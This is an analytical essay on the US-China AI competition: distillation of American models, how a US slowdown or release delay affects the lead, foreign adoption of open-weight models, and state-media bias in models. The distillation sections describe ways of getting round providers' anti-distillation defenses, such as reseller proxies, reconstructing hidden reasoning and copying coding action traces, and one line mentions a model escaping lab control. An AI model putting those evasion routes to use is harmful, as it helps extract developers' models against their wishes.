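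Distillation, which means training a model on another model's responses, has received the most attention. Developers can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the other model (CNAS 2026). Many companies legitimately distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission. The dispute is over Chinese firms that distill American companies' models at scale against those companies' wishes.

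Copying saves followers the most expensive part of the work. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model repeatedly attempts hard problems and learns from what succeeds. A follower can copy the resulting skill without repeating the search. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

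ChinaTalk relays the most detailed estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories, which comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

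A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings, and each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead, for a total of 13 months. Distillation removes 6.5 months, the equivalent of two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measures between public models, but they fit less well with a true lead of nine months.

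Other assumptions give different answers. At the same rate, Parrack's ninefold computing advantage would produce a lead of about ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of one to two years. The figure for distillation is even less certain, because there is little public evidence of how well distillation works at the frontier. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. That agrees with the institute's estimate, but Khan has written for the institute, so the two estimates may not be independent.

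ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it. But the evidence of copying covers some Chinese developers more than others. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects that many people now talk as if the whole country distills, although Anthropic's first report accused only three labs.

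### Whether American companies can stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use and check reasoning that customers send back to them. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers harvest 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1 percent of attempts, down from 54 percent. These are the companies' own figures, the defenses are only a few months old, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

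ChinaTalk gives several reasons to agree. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade much harder to stop than direct harvesting. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically.

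Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude works on a customer's software, its responses include the commands it uses to edit files and run tests, and many of them run on the customer's own machine. A Chinese laboratory can copy that sequence of actions without seeing the reasoning, then run the code to check whether it works. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused in February, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in that report and concentrated on coding. Copying this ability could also speed up a rival's AI research, which is mostly software work.

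### A worked example

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say the question is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. A simplified calculation illustrates why the answer varies so much, though it is not a forecast.

Suppose American laboratories start with a seven-month lead and work at half speed for 12 months. If Chinese laboratories are unaffected, the lead falls to one month. But if half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, that half also drops to half speed. Chinese laboratories then make nine months of progress (six from their own work and three from the dependent half) while American laboratories make six, so the lead falls only to four months.

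In general,

loss = T(1 − r)(1 − d),

where T is the length of the slowdown in months, r is American speed as a share of full speed, and d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. The product T(1 − r) is the time the slowdown gains for safety work. American laboratories can therefore gain the starting lead divided by (1 − d) before the lead is gone.

| Assumed dependent share (d) | Lead after 12 months at half speed | Time gained before a seven-month lead is gone |
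|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 months | 9.3 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 5.5 months | 28 months |

If d is 0.5, a unilateral slowdown can gain the extra year Amodei hopes for, but it would leave only one month of the US lead.

The values of d in the table are assumptions. The Institute for Progress estimate, in which distillation closes half of a 13-month gap, implies a d of 0.5 only if distillation closes half of any gap, so that its benefit shrinks as American models slow down. If distillation instead acts as a fixed bonus, like having four times the chips, Chinese laboratories would keep the whole bonus during an American slowdown, and d would be near zero until they had almost caught up. The effect is probably somewhere in between, because laboratories cannot copy a model that does not exist yet but can still copy a lot when the American lead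 is small.

There are two more reasons to be careful with high values of d. First, Tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips, espionage and researchers returning from the United States among the American contributions to Chinese AI, alongside distillation. A slowdown in American laboratories would not stop the smuggling or send the researchers back, so d must be lower than the American share of Chinese progress. Second, American progress would slow before Chinese progress did, because Chinese laboratories would still have months' worth of published American models to learn from.

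In the same model, whether the defenses against distillation that Amodei wants alongside a slowdown would let the United States slow down for longer depends on how distillation works. If distillation always closes half the gap, d is 0.5, and a slowdown can gain 13 months before it uses up a 6.5-month lead. If the companies stopped distillation completely and the lead eventually grew to 13 months, d would fall to zero and the slowdown would still gain 13 months, though the United States would stay further ahead during it. If distillation is instead a fixed bonus, stopping it would double the time gained, from 6.5 months to 13.

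### Pacing and release delay

ChinaTalk concludes that pacing would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Some of the lead would probably remain partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of computing power slows progress less than one might expect.

By the institute's figures, each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, so American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about that much of their lead. The loss would not grow if their computing power then kept growing as fast as China's. Giving up three quarters would set them back 6.5 months, about the whole public lead. On these figures, a modest limit would leave the United States ahead, but a severe one could erase its lead unless Chinese progress slowed as well.

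ChinaTalk is more optimistic about a release delay, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. The true gap would probably not narrow and might even widen.

In the worked example, the United States leads by seven months in public models and by nine months inside the laboratories. This version assumes that half of Chinese progress depends on American models. If American companies hold every model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories eventually fall three months behind where they would have been. The lead inside the laboratories grows from nine months to 12, but the public lead shrinks from seven months to four, because American releases are delayed by six months and Chinese releases by only three. Foreign customers can only buy what is public, so a release delay could protect American capability and still lose the United States some customers.

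The two policies also reduce different risks. A release delay gives testers more time before criminals or terrorists can use a model, but it does not prevent the model from escaping control inside the laboratory or a foreign government from stealing it. Pacing gives researchers more time to understand each generation of models before the next arrives. ChinaTalk notes that the two can be combined. A release delay would then recover some of the US lead lost to pacing.

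Some of the Institute for Progress's own analysts prefer a narrower kind of pacing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the AI they already have. The analysts are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they want the United States to extend its lead first. The Institute for Progress report behind their proposals recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as government help against distillation.

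### What could make the cost higher

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, doubts that American control of chips matters as much as these estimates imply. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a very large model on 50,000 Huawei chips and, by his account, came within a few months of the American frontier. If many Chinese companies can do the same, the 16-fold advantage will shrink.

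One such model proves that training on Chinese chips is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how many chips Chinese companies can get. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Huawei could put Chinese-made memory into only about 16 percent of its AI chips this year. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek, which is moving its software to Huawei's chips, has admitted that it lacks the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project likewise expected that China could not make its own computing power quickly enough to matter by 2027. Better Chinese chips are therefore a stronger objection to a slowdown of many years than to one of 12 months.

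Graylin also argues that better algorithms now bring larger gains than more computing power. Chinese laboratories have made original advances, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research that makes models more efficient, including a DeepSeek technique that reduces the memory a model needs. But American companies can use published techniques too. Epoch AI notes that if both sides gain equally from a technique, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. To overtake the United States, China would have to find better methods faster than American laboratories, which have many more chips for experiments, and keep those methods secret.

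The calculation would change more if Chinese firms chose to stop copying other firms' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not distill other firms' models, because doing so could help it catch up but was unlikely to put it ahead. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. If others followed, the American lead might grow for a while, but d would fall, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. ByteDance has other income and can get by with inferior models for a time, but start-ups that depend on their latest model have less reason to follow its example.

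The hardest objection to answer is that the formula ignores compounding gains, treating a month of progress as equally valuable whenever it happens. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a better model speeds up the search for the next one, so losing a month early can mean losing several months later. Suppose that automation would have let American laboratories work at 1.5 times today's pace, but a slowdown holds them to half of today's pace. If China continues at today's pace, a year of this cuts a seven-month lead to one month, as before. Without the slowdown, the lead would have grown to 13 months. The slowdown therefore leaves the lead 12 months shorter than it would have been, twice the loss the formula gives.

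If Chinese laboratories reached this stage while American ones were holding back, the lead could also reverse quickly. Some Chinese researchers doubt that laboratories used to copying would have the infrastructure for it, according to the Hindustan Times, but they are guessing about a process nobody has yet seen in full. The risk of a reversal makes the timing of a slowdown important. Slowing down before research speeds itself up would reduce the lead by roughly as much as the formula predicts, while slowing down during that process could reduce it far more, although extra time for safety would also be most valuable then.

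Caution can also reduce the revenue that American companies use to buy some of their chips, since an unreleased model earns nothing. The defenses against distillation already cost Anthropic an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. If that cut its computing power by 7 percent, it would lose about ten days of progress by the rule of 3.25 months per doubling. A long release delay would have a much larger effect, and investors might then supply less capital. ChinaTalk concludes, though, that the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese laboratories, because some customers would keep using an older American model.

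Graylin calls the premise that China would race ahead without rules "complete BS." He says that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release and that Chinese law makes laboratories liable for harm, but that these rules have hardly slowed Chinese companies. His account is evidence that a country can regulate AI and keep developing it, but it gives little reason to expect Chinese laboratories to slow down because American ones did.

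### How large a lead would be enough

Opinion about the US lead changes faster than the measured lead. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) in July, when Kimi K3 came out, but government testers put that model about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Axios had a point commercially, since a model that is nearly as good and costs 40 percent less can take customers from a better one even if its makers haven't caught up.

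Qian has examined why such fears persist and groups them into a "but China" bundle of six beliefs. Three are about AI's inputs and three are about its outputs, which are commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people often mistake a Chinese ambition for an achievement, or a resource for a capability.

Qian concludes that none of China's advantages in talent, electricity and data would matter much over the length of a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the widely noticed return of a few famous researchers to China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is of limited use without advanced chips and memory to run on it. Chinese and American laboratories begin training on largely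 the same internet text, only about 1.1 percent of which is in Chinese. More of the progress now comes from later stages of training, for which Chinese laboratories still buy specialized data.

This is convincing for a slowdown of about a year, which is too short to turn an advantage in electricity generation into one in chips. Her argument is less complete for the other three beliefs. Someone can be right to worry that Chinese products will spread abroad even if American models stay ahead, so that worry doesn't necessarily come from confusion about frontier capability.

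Her question about how far ahead is far enough can be answered once someone specifies how much time a slowdown should gain and how much of the lead should remain at the end. Suppose the United States wants to gain 12 months and finish three months ahead. If Chinese progress does not depend on American progress at all, the United States needs a 15-month lead, which is longer than any current estimate of its lead. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, it needs nine months, which is ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead today. Officials who want a bigger lead before any slowdown could state how much time they want to gain and how much of the lead they want to keep.

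## Whose AI other countries use

A technical lead helps the United States spread its norms only if it attracts foreign users, and the evidence since 2024 that it does is mixed. American companies have had the most capable models throughout that period, but Chinese models now account for more than half of all downloads of leading open-weight language models. American companies are still far ahead in the market for paid, closed models.

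### What buyers look for

Capability matters most to customers with hard problems, such as a software company that wants an AI agent to work alone for hours. Most questions are easier. Stanford researchers cited in Foreign Affairs found that models running on a person's own device could accurately answer 71 percent of queries in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2023. A ministry that wants to summarize letters may notice little difference between the best model and one that is a year old.

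When several models are good enough, price matters more. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects American lectures about communism to "fall on deaf ears" where Chinese firms sell cheaper models, especially if Washington offers no alternative. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing, recommends that China seize market share in "intermediate countries" at the lowest possible cost, even at a loss. He talks regularly with Chinese officials, but his advice is not state policy.

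Language and law also affect which models countries use. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. Its report *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) says that people mostly use models from their own region, and that developers often prefer models that best represent their language. Governments like open-weight models because they can train them further on local data, under their own laws and on their own hardware.

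Finally, a buyer has to consider whether the supplier might cut off access. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) recommends that Washington promote American cloud services and models in developing countries. It counts as advantages that the United States can restrict access to cloud computing when it needs to, and that customers who want to leave must pay for new infrastructure, software and training. A foreign government could see both as reasons not to buy. The Chinese way of spreading AI has no off switch, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article from October 2026. That is a safety problem, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, but it also makes such models attractive to a government that worries about sanctions.

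### Two national choices

South Korea is trying to build its own AI models rather than depend on the United States or China. In mid-2025 its government chose five companies, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, to develop competitive domestic models. Hugging Face presents the program as an example of governments seeking sovereignty over AI. By February 2026, three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. An American start-up, Reflection AI, still secured a role there by offering open weights. In March 2026, it and South Korea announced a data center partnership that would also bring open-weight frontier models to the country.

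Singapore's choice was more directly between American and Chinese models. Its national AI program develops language models for Southeast Asia by adapting other developers' open models. It had built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. The program and Alibaba emphasized that Qwen had been trained broadly in the region's languages and that the finished model could run on an ordinary laptop. The strongest American models were not candidates because their developers do not publish the weights.

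### What the counts show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It tracks about 1,500 leading open language models by their downloads, their derivatives (new models that people make by training an existing one further) and their traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks at which models scientists use in their papers.

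| Measure | Latest result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | Chinese models 1.15 billion, American 723 million, European 163 million | Closed models; whether anyone used the file; a company that downloads once and runs the model for years |
| New derivatives, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% built on Chinese models | How many people use each derivative |
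| Text processed through OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 72.7% by Chinese models | Closed models; open models outside the month's top ten; customers who buy elsewhere |
| Papers that use a single model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | Chinese models 60.5% of open-weight choices | Businesses and governments |
| Revenue (80,000 Hours) | Six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn | Free use of open models; where the customers are |

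China's share of model downloads depends heavily on what one counts. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models received 62 percent of new downloads between March 2025 and March 2026, and American models received 32 percent. Hugging Face puts China's share at 41 percent for roughly the same year, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5 percent. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts China at 17.1 percent in one tally, using internal records that exclude duplicate downloads. Its data cover an earlier period and include image models. Models with no clear national origin make up about half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so including them in the total lowers every country's share.

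Downloads also overstate the importance of very small models, partly because automated software tests download them repeatedly. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in the site's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year analysis. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other companies combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Few of those downloads are evidence of which system a foreign ministry or bank relies on.

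Model use is more balanced in the research papers. Of the papers that use a single model family, 22 percent use Qwen, which is half of those that use an open-weight model. Open models therefore account for about 44 percent of these papers. Chinese models account for about 27 percent. More than half of the papers use a closed model, and most leading closed models are American.

None of these measures shows where the users live. Hugging Face does not offer download counts by region, as Lambert's newsletter Interconnects points out, so a student in Ohio who tries Qwen counts the same as a bank in Nairobi. This gap is serious because the argument about influence is mostly about countries like Kenya. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, asserts that Chinese open models are becoming the standard base for national AI projects across the developing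 world, but the totals it cites are worldwide. Its one figure for foreign sales is that the Chinese company MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from customers abroad who pay to use its models over the internet.

### When a better model wins users

Among open models, the better ones won users. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. About eight months later, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models. Lambert and Brand explain that a small advantage in performance can produce a large one in adoption, since users of open models tend to pick the best available. The US lead at the frontier did not help win these users, because the strongest American models were closed.

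The Chinese advantage may not last. Meta's models handled 37.4 percent of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later Meta no longer appeared in the top ten. By then Xiaomi, a phone maker that had only recently begun to release models, had 27.2 percent. The high switching costs in the third step of the argument don't apply to customers on a marketplace, who can switch by changing a line of code. Those costs are much higher for a government that has moved its records into one company's cloud.

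American open models can still attract users. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with the norm for its size and age. They find that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times the norm, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well below it. This suggests that many developers have no loyalty to Chinese models in particular. But quality may not be enough to regain the lead in total use. The Interconnects article *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026 and still have far fewer users.

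Another Foreign Affairs article estimates that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent, which makes it easier for American companies to serve millions of customers. A Chinese company with few chips can still reach users abroad by publishing its model's weights, because those users supply the hardware. Much of that hardware comes from Nvidia, a US company. A hospital in Brazil, for example, might run a Chinese model on American chips in an American company's data center, and both countries could then count the hospital as a user of their AI.

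### Diffusion at home

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends less on inventing a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, than on spreading it through the whole economy. Commentators often cite this spread, called diffusion, as a reason to expect China to win, because China puts so much effort into applying AI in factories and public services.

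Ding himself thinks the United States is better at it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles. His book makes the same case for technology in general, according to The Wire China. He also told the podcast behind EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that China was "still very much a fast follower" in invention.

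A Foreign Affairs article of November 2026, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval carried in Russian, also credits the United States with the advantage in adoption and gives newer examples. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments rushed to install its model, but many ran it on standalone machines, separate from their other software. Some small hospitals had no system for collecting the necessary data, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records. American companies are also more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud services, and the US market for business software is about ten times as large.

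Some of the article's other figures are old, including a 2022 cloud index and a count of research papers from 2015 to 2019. It also uses the same kind of evidence as Ding, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) takes the opposite view, that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in ports, power grids and factories. Estimates of AI use don't settle the disagreement. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese used AI. But it also cites a McKinsey survey from March of that year, which found nearly equal use in Greater China and North America, with more regular use at work in Greater China.

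All of this evidence is about use inside the two countries. A large software industry at home gives American companies products to sell abroad, but a country can also apply AI well without anyone else copying it. The domestic evidence is more useful for judging a common fear, described by Qian, that the United States is good at the frontier and China is good at everything else, so a slowdown would give up the only American advantage. If Ding is right, the United States has other advantages too. Cloud services, electronic records and ties between universities and companies took decades to build, and a year of slower progress at the frontier would not remove them.

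### How caution affects the choice

Pacing affects foreign buyers mainly by changing how capable the available models are. That would matter to a software company with a hard problem, but much less to a ministry that uses AI to summarize letters.

Delaying or restricting a model's release affects its availability, and the effect on US influence depends on how long the delay or restriction lasts. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects Chinese AI to raise the same concerns about six months later. Suppose an American company offers a model like that only to selected customers for four months. Other foreign buyers have to wait, but no Chinese company can sell them an equivalent model in the meantime. If the restriction lasts for a year, a Chinese company could be the only one selling them such a model for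 up to six months. That period would be shorter if the restriction also slowed Chinese developers by giving them less to copy.

We can hardly tell from the available figures whether American restrictions drive foreign customers away, because American companies mostly restrict closed models, while the counts of downloads, derivatives and marketplace traffic cover open ones. A researcher would need sales by country from before and after each restriction, and companies rarely publish those. Claims that foreign customers have left because of American caution therefore need better evidence than China's share of downloads.

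Keeping weights closed for safety more clearly reduces US influence. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a developer worried about misuse has good reason not to release the weights, but this excludes it from projects like Singapore's. Companies also keep models closed to charge for them, and Meta lost users in a year when it released few models. Caution can therefore explain only part of the American weakness in open models, and nobody has measured how much.

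How a company restricts a model probably matters too. A bank that loses a service overnight will see American suppliers as unreliable, whether a safety test or a trade dispute caused it. If the company announces the restriction early and keeps the older model running, the bank loses much less. A company may therefore lose fewer customers with a slower but predictable release schedule than with a fast one that has sudden suspensions.

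### Export limits

The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China to deny a rival computing power, so an official could support the limits even if they thought AI was completely safe. The United States can therefore lose foreign customers through export limits even if it takes no precautions against AI accidents.

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, shows how far such limits can extend beyond China. It would have let 18 close allies and partners buy advanced chips fairly freely while capping sales to most other countries. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule was meant both to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to address the danger that people might misuse advanced models to develop weapons. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due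 to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. One of its complaints was that the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Because the caps never applied, nobody knows how many buyers they would have pushed toward Chinese suppliers.

The administration has since introduced its own limits. In November 2026, after a spy scandal at Nvidia, the Commerce Department announced new controls on AI and semiconductors. In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026) considers them the most serious attempt so far to close the loopholes in earlier rules, though significant loopholes remain. If these controls lead Gulf customers to turn to Chinese suppliers, the loss will result from US competition with China, not from caution about AI risk.

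The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* criticizes Washington for putting too much effort into restricting computing power and too little into winning markets, while Chinese companies build strong positions in open-source AI and cloud services. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to correct this. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government helps promote and finance the ones it selects. Lee (2026) describes supporters' concern that the United States will lose its ability to shape AI norms and practices in Southeast Asia if it does not do better than China there.

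Download counts can't measure the program's results either, because the program sells infrastructure and services. Signed contracts would be better evidence, but some buyers would have chosen American suppliers anyway. The program will have made a difference if a government that was leaning toward a Chinese offer chooses the American package and still uses it after the financing ends.

### What China offers

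China combines free models with training and public services. At a July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai, where China also launched an international AI organization, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. He also promised to set up AI application centers with regional groups such as the African Union and to help deploy Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training program is small, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country if more than a hundred countries share them. Mazu may do more for China's reputation, because flood warnings are useful even to people who will never compare chatbots.

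At a later summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for its members. The Daily Jagran (2026) describes the plan as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. So far it is only a proposal, and a shared cloud would need chips that China has trouble supplying even to its own companies. By contrast, Trump's message to Asian and Pacific leaders that November praised American leadership in "superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation," though he added that "we have to be very careful" about its bad elements.

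The free models are the most valuable part of what China offers, but their availability depends on the interests of the companies that make them. Alibaba opened Qwen to bring customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek opened its models to attract researchers, according to The Cipher Brief. Baidu and Moonshot started out mostly closed and moved toward open release only between February and July 2025, according to *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. They could move back just as quickly. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. Foreign users would keep the versions they already had, but to get newer ones they would have to buy access from a Chinese company that might cut them off.

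## Whether AI models spread their makers' values

Many American writers assume that foreigners who use Chinese models will absorb Chinese ideas. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a think-tank paper from the Biden years, treats each country's values as part of its technology. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, explains how the influence might work. Chinese law requires models to favor the Communist Party's account of events, and people increasingly trust AI as a source of truth, so Chinese models would spread the party's account around the world.

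AI models can spread their makers' values only if Chinese and American models give different answers, the differences survive when foreign developers modify the models, and the answers change users' beliefs. There is good evidence that the answers differ. The evidence on whether the differences survive modification is mixed, and there is very little evidence on how ordinary use affects users' beliefs.

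### How values enter a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which picks up whatever opinions are common in the text. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant. People or other models rate its answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers like those rated highly. Many developers also write rules for how the model should handle politics and train it to follow them. After training, a company can add filters that block or replace an answer before the user sees it.

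The law can affect every stage of a model's development. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values," while American law has no equivalent requirement.

The ways a model's maker influences its answers to foreign users depend on how they access it. In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Someone who downloads the open-weight R1 model avoids those filters but still gets the effects of pretraining and post-training.

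### Comparing models by country

The broadest comparison is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The researchers asked each model to describe a figure, such as Edward Snowden. They then gave the description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how its writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because small changes in wording can change a model's answer to a direct political question.

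American models questioned in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models questioned in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups of models differed in both country of origin and the language used, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

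The models differed most along a dimension from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which explained 54.7 percent of the variation. The next dimension, which had criticism of China at one end, explained only 11.3 percent. As a group, models from Arab countries stood out more than Chinese ones.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which national bias appears. They compared the base and finished versions of seven small open-weight models, four Chinese, two American and one French. They gave each model short accounts of disputes, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers so that a preference for the defender or for the first answer would cancel out.

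In English, six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved the other way, and their odds of a pro-China choice fell by a factor of two to eight. Of the other three Chinese models, two moved toward China and one moved slightly away, but none ended up clearly favoring China. Six of seven models moving in the expected direction is weak evidence that post-training favors the maker's country, though the sizes of the shifts make chance a less likely explanation.

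Qwen's preference for China depended heavily on the other country. It favored China over the United States by odds of about 77 to 1, but over Indonesia by only about 2 to 1. An Indonesian official using that model would be more likely to encounter bias against the West than against Indonesia.

CAISI tests directly for official Chinese narratives, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio, with DeepSeek V3.1 following such talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

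In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. So a user in Mexico City or Cairo would seldom get the party's line from Kimi, even when asking about Chinese politics. CAISI is part of a government that is promoting American AI. Its test also covers only Chinese narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat American ones.

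### The language of the question

American models also give different answers in Chinese. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced part of the difference to Chinese state media. They searched a public collection of training text for passages that overlapped heavily with articles the party had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of the collection, and 24 percent of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A developer could not remove this material just by excluding official sites, since only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites.

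To find out whether such text changes a model, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese about Chinese politics that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favorable to the government, but less so than training on the scripted articles.

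Commercial models show the pattern we would expect from this experiment. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to Beijing 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it no more often than chance. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

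This may not conflict with Bladon and Bent's conclusion that bias comes from post-training, because the two studies mostly measure different things. Bladon and Bent's main result concerns English, and when they switched to Chinese, all seven base models shifted at least slightly toward China before any post-training, which suggests that the training text mattered. Post-training may determine most of a model's general national preference, while the text available in a language shifts its answers in that language.

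The pattern has exceptions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found DeepSeek 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese. It suggests that the company may have trained the model for foreign audiences, but calls this explanation speculative.

The problem could be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, finds that state media account for 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur, the highest share among these languages.

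Beijing can therefore influence the answers American models give even if no one buys a Chinese model. A larger American market share would not prevent this, nor would faster development if companies collected more of the same text. Checking training data more carefully, which is a form of caution, could reduce the influence but would take time.

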